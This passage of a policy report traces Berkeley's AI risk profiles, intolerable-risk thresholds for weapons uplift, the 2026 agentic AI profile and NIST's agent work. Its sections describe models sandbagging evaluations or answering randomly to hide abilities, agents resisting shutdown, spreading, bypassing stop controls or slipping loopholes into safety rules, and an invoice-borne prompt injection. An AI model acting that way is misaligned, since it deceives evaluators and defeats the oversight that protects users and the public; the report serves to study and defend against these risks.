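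An empty form is weak evidence that nobody used the profile, because a company can use guidance without telling the OECD. Still, neither the listing nor the endorsements identify a developer that changed a decision because of the profile.

### Limits on intolerable risk

The profile left developers to set their own limits on unacceptable risk. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define such limits. The governments of 27 countries and the EU said they would also work on limits before the next summit, in France. In February 2025, Raman, Madkour and colleagues offered both groups a starting point in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*.

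An intolerable-risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, above which a model's risk is unacceptable unless the developer reduces it. Raman and colleagues define these risks broadly, including inequality, economic loss, severe harm to public safety and human rights, and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm can come from deliberate misuse, from malfunction, or from a chain of events that nobody intended.

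The definition in the November 2024 draft covered only dangerous abilities that malicious people could exploit. In response to a December workshop and comments by e-mail, the team added harms that can build up gradually, such as discrimination and job losses, and wrote three case studies.

The broader scope made some limits harder to apply. Raman and colleagues say a limit should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Chemists scoring a plan for making a weapon can probably agree, but people could keep arguing about whether a change in values is unwelcome. The proposed limit on economic disruption depends partly on whether there are safeguards such as a basic income, which a developer can't provide.

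The recommendations on weapons are much more precise and show how the main principles work. Evaluators compare what people can do with a model against a base case, usually what they can do with the internet alone. One group of volunteers plans a fictitious attack using the internet, another uses the internet and the model, and experts score both sets of plans. Raman and colleagues would treat an increase of 25 percentage points in accuracy as intolerable. If the first group scored 20% and the second 47%, the model would be over the limit.

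They warn against using only other AI models as the base case, because the standard would then loosen with every release. If three models in a row each added 20 points, starting from the score with the internet alone, each would stay within a 25-point limit on the increase over the previous score, but the third would be 60 points above the internet-only score.

The 25-point limit also includes a safety margin. Raman and colleagues consider 25 points a "substantial" increase in danger and want developers to stop there, before the "severe" level at which a novice could perform like an expert. They note that this limit is stricter than Anthropic's red line. The margin matters most for downloadable models, which nobody can recall. For some risks, they would also ignore a model's safeguards when judging whether it exceeds the limit, since users can often get around those safeguards.

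Ideally, developers would weigh how likely each harm is against how severe it would be, but estimates for rare disasters are very uncertain. Raman and colleagues cite an estimate that an accidental release from a laboratory could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. If each pandemic killed the full 80 million, the average would be about 6,000 to 143,000 deaths a year. Other researchers disputed even this range. Companies mostly base their limits on what a model can do because that is easier to measure, although it is an imperfect stand-in for risk.

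This uncertainty is why Raman and colleagues call for "good, not perfect" limits. Good data on catastrophes would mostly become available after catastrophes have happened, so anyone who waits for it will set the limit too late. They would rather set a cautious limit now and revise it as evidence comes in. Some harmless models will exceed a cautious limit, but they say that crossing it need not always stop development and may only call for stronger precautions. They also don't want small, detectable increases in danger to count as intolerable, because that would give developers a reason not to look for them.

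They don't think companies should set these limits alone, because a company and the public may accept very different risks. In a survey of experts they cite, between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the limits.

### A model that deceives its evaluators

All of this testing assumes that a model shows its full abilities. One case study deals with a model that hides what it can do. If it deliberately did badly on a test of weapons knowledge, its developer might release it widely, and a terrorist could then get the help that the test was supposed to rule out.

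Raman and colleagues are confident that no developer should let a model become able to deceive its evaluators substantially and persistently, but they are less sure how to detect this. Methods for catching deception directly were not reliable enough, so they suggest testing whether a model can tell a test from real use, which a deceptive model would need to do. A model that guesses will be right about half the time, and they would treat 60% accuracy as intolerable unless there is strong evidence that the model's goals match its developer's.

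A model that only guesses would get at least 12 out of 20 questions right about a quarter of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 only about 3% of the time. Raman and colleagues ask for large samples, and for more testing when the margin of error overlaps the limit. A score of 52% on 100 questions would not clear the model, because the margin is roughly ten points either way, but the same score on 1,000 questions would clear it.

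They admit that a larger sample does not solve the worst problem: a model that could already recognize tests might deliberately answer at random and score 50% however capable it became. Their best hope is to train gradually and test often, so that they catch the ability before the model is good enough to hide it. This is another reason to increase compute in small steps, because a developer that jumps to a much larger model may miss the period when the test still works.

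### Ten years, annual updates and the roadmap

Barrett and colleagues kept the 2022 requirement that guidance stay usable for ten years, but also expect to update the profile about once a year. Version 1.1 was the "first annual update", according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*.

Both aims can be met if only the details change, and Barrett and colleagues tell readers to replace outdated resources with newer ones. The nine steps barely changed in the first revision, though one revision is little evidence that they will last. The details became outdated faster. The list of leading models in version 1.1 dates from August 2024, and the executive order behind its 10^26 figure had been revoked by the end of the month in which the profile came out.

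Frequent updates make the profile harder to use as a legal standard. If someone sues a company in 2027 over a model it trained in 2024, the two sides may disagree about which version of the profile describes the care the company should have taken.

Like the 2022 paper, the profile has a roadmap of topics not yet ready for guidance, such as how to measure a model's potential to improve itself and how to detect a model that tampers with the measurements people use to judge it. Version 1.1 also lists AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction, often by using software tools. Barrett and colleagues feared that agents might learn to deceive people or undermine human control, but thought too little was known about agents in practice to give much usable advice.

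The roadmap is a form of foresight, like the 2016 scenarios' lists of work that people would later wish they had started. It is more useful in one respect, because the team assigned the work to itself and later wrote a separate profile for agents. It was not an especially early warning, because Anthropic had already released an experimental version of Claude that could operate a computer, and OpenAI released an agent called Operator around the same time as version 1.1.

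The roadmap is also hard to reconcile with the argument for "good, not perfect" limits. All five people who wrote the threshold recommendations had also worked on the profile, where they held back most advice on agents until it could meet their criteria. A month later, they argued that rough limits now are better than precise ones after the damage is done. The profile did include one rough limit, against building or deploying agents that could cause physical or psychological harm and had a substantial chance of disregarding what people intended, as long as nobody could adequately prevent or detect this. A company launching an agent in the spring of 2025 would have found that limit, a general warning to be very careful, and little else written specifically for agents.

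## Guidance for AI agents and the test of 2025 and 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main US policy on advanced AI, in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. By then, Barrett and colleagues had finished version 1.1 of their profile for general-purpose models, and the team working on intolerable-risk thresholds had finished most of its paper. Several of the center's documents drew on the order, so parts of them were out of date almost as soon as they were published.

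Some of the order's results outlived it. NIST developed its profile for generative AI under the order, according to *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of threats to AI agents, and was still referring people to that profile a year after the revocation. The Initiative had tied most of its guidance to the AI RMF, which was more durable than the order because Congress had asked for it. A president can cancel an order quickly, but has little reason to withdraw a voluntary framework that companies already use.

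The center could not count on the officials who might adopt its drafts to share its priorities. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI wanted agents to be "widely adopted with confidence", according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which also mentions "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". An agency with those goals may still want guidance on security, because customers won't trust agents that attackers can hijack, but it is probably less eager for guidance on catastrophic risks.

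### Why agents needed a separate profile

Version 1.1 had listed agents on its roadmap for later work. Thirteen months later, in February 2026, Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman, Krystal Jackson, Evan Murphy and Charlotte Yuan published the 67-page *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which, like its predecessor, builds on the AI RMF. The profile is voluntary, although PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), a long summary from a trade news site, often says it "mandates" things.

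In January 2026, *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) pointed out that organizations using NIST's generative AI profile still had to design their own agent registers and ways of enforcing rules while agents ran.

Madkour and colleagues think guidance written for models mostly applies to agents too, but leaves out too much. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its e-mail and bank account so it can pay suppliers. Tests of the underlying model might show that it reads invoices accurately and refuses to help with fraud, but not what the agent does when an invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account, or what happens when it passes a wrong figure to a second agent that files the company's taxes. The danger depends on the agent's tools and permissions and on the other agents it deals with, so somebody has to assess the whole system.

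The profile sorts the risks into seven categories. Many are familiar from chatbots, but agents can make them worse. One agent's false output can become another's input, and a malicious prompt can spread among agents like a computer worm. Agents might also automate several stages of a cyber or biological attack. The most severe category is loss of control, where agents act faster than anyone can monitor them, resist shutdown, or acquire resources and spread on their own. Madkour and colleagues also worry about agents that deceive their evaluators. For example, a company might ask an agent to help draft its own safety rules, and the agent could quietly favor rules with loopholes.

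An agent that is safe on its own may still do harm when combined with others. Madkour and colleagues therefore want testers to run agents together, and to see how they perform when part of the system fails or a deadline is close.

### Autonomy, oversight and monitoring

The profile has six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person controls the system directly, to L5, where the user only observes. The scale resembles an earlier one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), with a level for no autonomy added at the bottom. Over the earlier scale's five levels, the user's role changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer.

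Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The same agent could pay invoices with a bookkeeper approving each payment, or with the bookkeeper only reading a list afterwards. For L4 and L5, Madkour and colleagues want an emergency shutdown, complete activity logs and a permission system. They also want companies that buy agents to insist on knowing their level of autonomy.

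I think this is more useful than asking whether a system is "autonomous", but somebody has to assign the level, and a vendor has an incentive to pick a low one. The label can also become wrong without any change to the software. For example, a bookkeeper who is labeled an approver but approves 500 payments a day without reading them is really an observer.

Human oversight gets harder as agents get faster. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one, the reviewer can check only 30, or 3%. Madkour and colleagues therefore recommend leaving routine actions to automated monitoring, sending unusual or high-stakes ones to a person, and taking the most critical issues to a senior committee. For example, a regular payment to a known supplier would go through automatically, but a large payment to a new account would wait for approval.

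This works only if the automated monitoring picks out the right cases, since people mostly see what it flags. Where the stakes are lower, Madkour and colleagues accept "guardian agents", AI systems that watch other AI systems. They would treat an agent as untrusted and confine it to a closed environment if people can't follow its reasoning well enough. Confinement is a sensible backup because it limits the damage even when the monitoring misses something.

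They also want alerts when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and an automatic shutdown if it gets into systems or data outside its authorized scope. The shutdown may be partial, for instance cutting off the agent's access to a bank account but not to e-mail. People should keep a manual way to stop the agent, guard against the agent bypassing it, and find the cause of a shutdown before restarting the agent. Companies should report incidents to oversight bodies and to public databases.

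All this logging can amount to surveillance of the people who work with the agent. Madkour and colleagues would record only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypt it, and limit how long it is kept. These precautions reduce the conflict with privacy but don't remove it, because investigators often learn only after an accident which records they needed.

The team admits that many of the measurement techniques are immature and that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose models. It also expects competition to lead some companies to neglect this work, which is a serious problem because the guidance is voluntary.

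### NIST turns to agents

The Initiative launched the profile at an online event on February 11, 2026, according to Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile* (2026). Six days later, NIST announced its own program on agent standards, with guidelines to follow "in the months ahead". NIST had been collecting advice since January 8 through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), with a deadline of March 9. The profile therefore appeared at about the best time to offer NIST a ready-made draft, while the agency was still asking for advice on what to write.

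Singapore's government had issued a framework for agents in January, before the Berkeley profile came out. *Agentic AI Governance Frameworks 2026* (giovannicoletta, 2026) discusses both and finds that they emphasize human oversight and accountability.

The profile's format also matched what commenters were asking NIST for. NIST received more than 80 substantive comments, and Wallsten and Lam (2026) report in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that the most common request was to add material on agents to existing frameworks instead of starting a new one. The Berkeley researchers had just done this for the AI RMF. But Wallsten and Lam don't list the profile among the frameworks cited across the comments. They don't list the center among the commenters either, though that list is a selection.

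NIST has since published a lot on agents, much of it preliminary. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that existing practices need adapting. Two blog posts, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), dealt with how to identify an agent and decide what it may do. In November, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) announced a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, with comments due by December 18.

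The most practical document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST issued in October 2026 with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. It contains ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It advises them to give an agent only the access it needs, expect it to find and exploit weaknesses in their security, and be able to stop it quickly. They should also learn from near-misses and notify the government of incidents. One practice is to coordinate with affected parties, but Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims exposed.

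Much of this resembles the Berkeley profile. The similarity is poor evidence that the profile had any influence, because limiting access and rehearsing for incidents are old advice in computer security, and the three agencies say they built on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance. No NIST document is known to cite the profile.

There are better signs that comments from Anthropic and Microsoft had an effect. Wallsten and Lam report that both companies told NIST in March that the government's definitions of a security incident did not fit an agent that causes harm while it has authorized access. The October document defines a new kind of incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules, and explains how this differs from the older definition. Incidents at AI companies might have led NIST to the same definition anyway, but there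 is no similar record for the Berkeley profile of a specific complaint followed by a specific remedy.

### Who has used the profile

The clearest use of the Berkeley profile so far is in research. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how far companies that deploy agents help society withstand the failures. Instead of inventing their own list of good practices, they used the profile's high-priority steps.

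They sorted the steps by whether each mainly affects society's background vulnerability, the prevention of harm or society's recovery from it, and grouped them into 14 indicators. They found the profile's coverage thin in two areas, so they added an indicator for each, one on how critical the settings are where a company deploys agents and one on AI tools for defenders. Then they searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

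Microsoft did best where safety coincided with its product strategy, such as giving agents verifiable identities and selling security tools. It did worse on limits set in advance, duties to shut agents down, remedies for people harmed, and disclosure of incidents. Microsoft had addressed these subjects, however. Risk thresholds accounted for 25 of the passages, more than any other indicator, and remedies for errors for another 15. Simons and colleagues found a gap between how seriously Microsoft's researchers engaged with such problems and what the company had committed to do.

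The profile helped outsiders identify what Microsoft had not promised, but this does not show that Microsoft or anyone else changed a decision because of it. Simons and colleagues could see only public documents, so Microsoft may do more than it discloses, or less than it says. They also chose the profile partly because "a better alternative is not yet available". The Initiative's funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supported their study, so their use of the profile was not entirely independent.

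*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for organizing AI audits, links its category for agents most strongly to guidance from outside Berkeley: documents from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and OWASP, a software security nonprofit, and a standard called AIUC-1. The Cloud Security Alliance's document, like Berkeley's, is a profile of the AI RMF for agents, so the two compete directly.

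### The European route

Europe connects guidance to law much more directly. The EU's AI Act places general duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can meet them. Companies that choose not to sign the code must still meet these duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since August 2, 2026.

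This almost reverses the soft-law argument from 2022, because the legislators acted first and then needed the details. An outside group with good text could still have influenced those details, perhaps more easily, because the drafters had to produce something.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to decide in advance which risks they would accept, much as the Berkeley threshold paper recommends. But 16 companies had already promised something similar in Seoul nine months before that paper appeared, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the paper influenced the code. There is no known record of the center contributing to the code. The center's earlier companion document on the AI Act may help a company that already uses the Berkeley guidance, though a company worried about fines would probably start with the code.

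### Too slow and too weak?

The main objection to the Initiative's approach is that AI now changes too fast for standards to keep up, and that companies can ignore the standards once they arrive. Some of the best evidence comes from NIST's work. In August 2025, NIST proposed sets of security controls for particular uses of AI, including two for agents. Fourteen months later, on October 20, 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed no drafts for agents and only one draft overall, an outline for predictive AI. That day's update was a name change, made because a new executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

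Defenders of the Initiative can answer that drafts should be prepared in advance because agencies are slow. The October practices support this. They came out soon after what ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes as alarming reports in September of AI systems eluding their makers' control, and they refer throughout to controls NIST had already published. The agencies probably saved time by building on existing text, but that text was NIST's own.

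A second case is harder to judge. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help people get from an AI system. Twenty-one months earlier, the Berkeley researchers had recommended a way to measure uplift, with a numerical limit. But others had also run early experiments to measure it, and NIST may have drawn on any of this work.

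Having a draft ready does much less to address weakness, because an authority can decide not to use it. In April 2026, US banking agencies put generative AI and agents outside the scope of their guidance on managing the risks of models, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies on September 29, and that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November the administration had not said how it would check on them.

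By then, ABC News reported, CAISI had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director had lasted only days in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It was still producing guidance, including the November draft, so outsiders were getting more advice on how to test models and fewer results from the government's own tests. This was nearly the opposite of what the security experts at the 2022 workshop had wanted.

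Courts and insurers can still give voluntary standards force, as Barrett and colleagues argued in 2022. Wallsten and Lam expect this to happen with a published NIST standard, and think it would probably enter government purchasing rules too. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told financial institutions that those who engage early may help shape standards before they affect procurement and supervision. Both analyses concern NIST standards, however. A court could also consider the Berkeley profile, but a company could more easily dismiss it as one university's opinion.

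Setting standards quickly also carries a risk. Wallsten and Lam warn that whichever design NIST picks for agents' identities will become the default, which could give one company a lasting advantage and keep smaller ones out. In 2019, the Initiative cited lock-in as a reason to coordinate soon, but an early standard with a bad design would also cause lock-in.

The case for ready drafts is clearest in banking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* reported in October 2026 that banks, vendors and regulators still had no shared framework or language for the reliability of agents, which made it hard for regulators to compare agents across banks. Regulators in that position plainly need a text, but the Berkeley profile had been available for eight months and had not become the shared framework.
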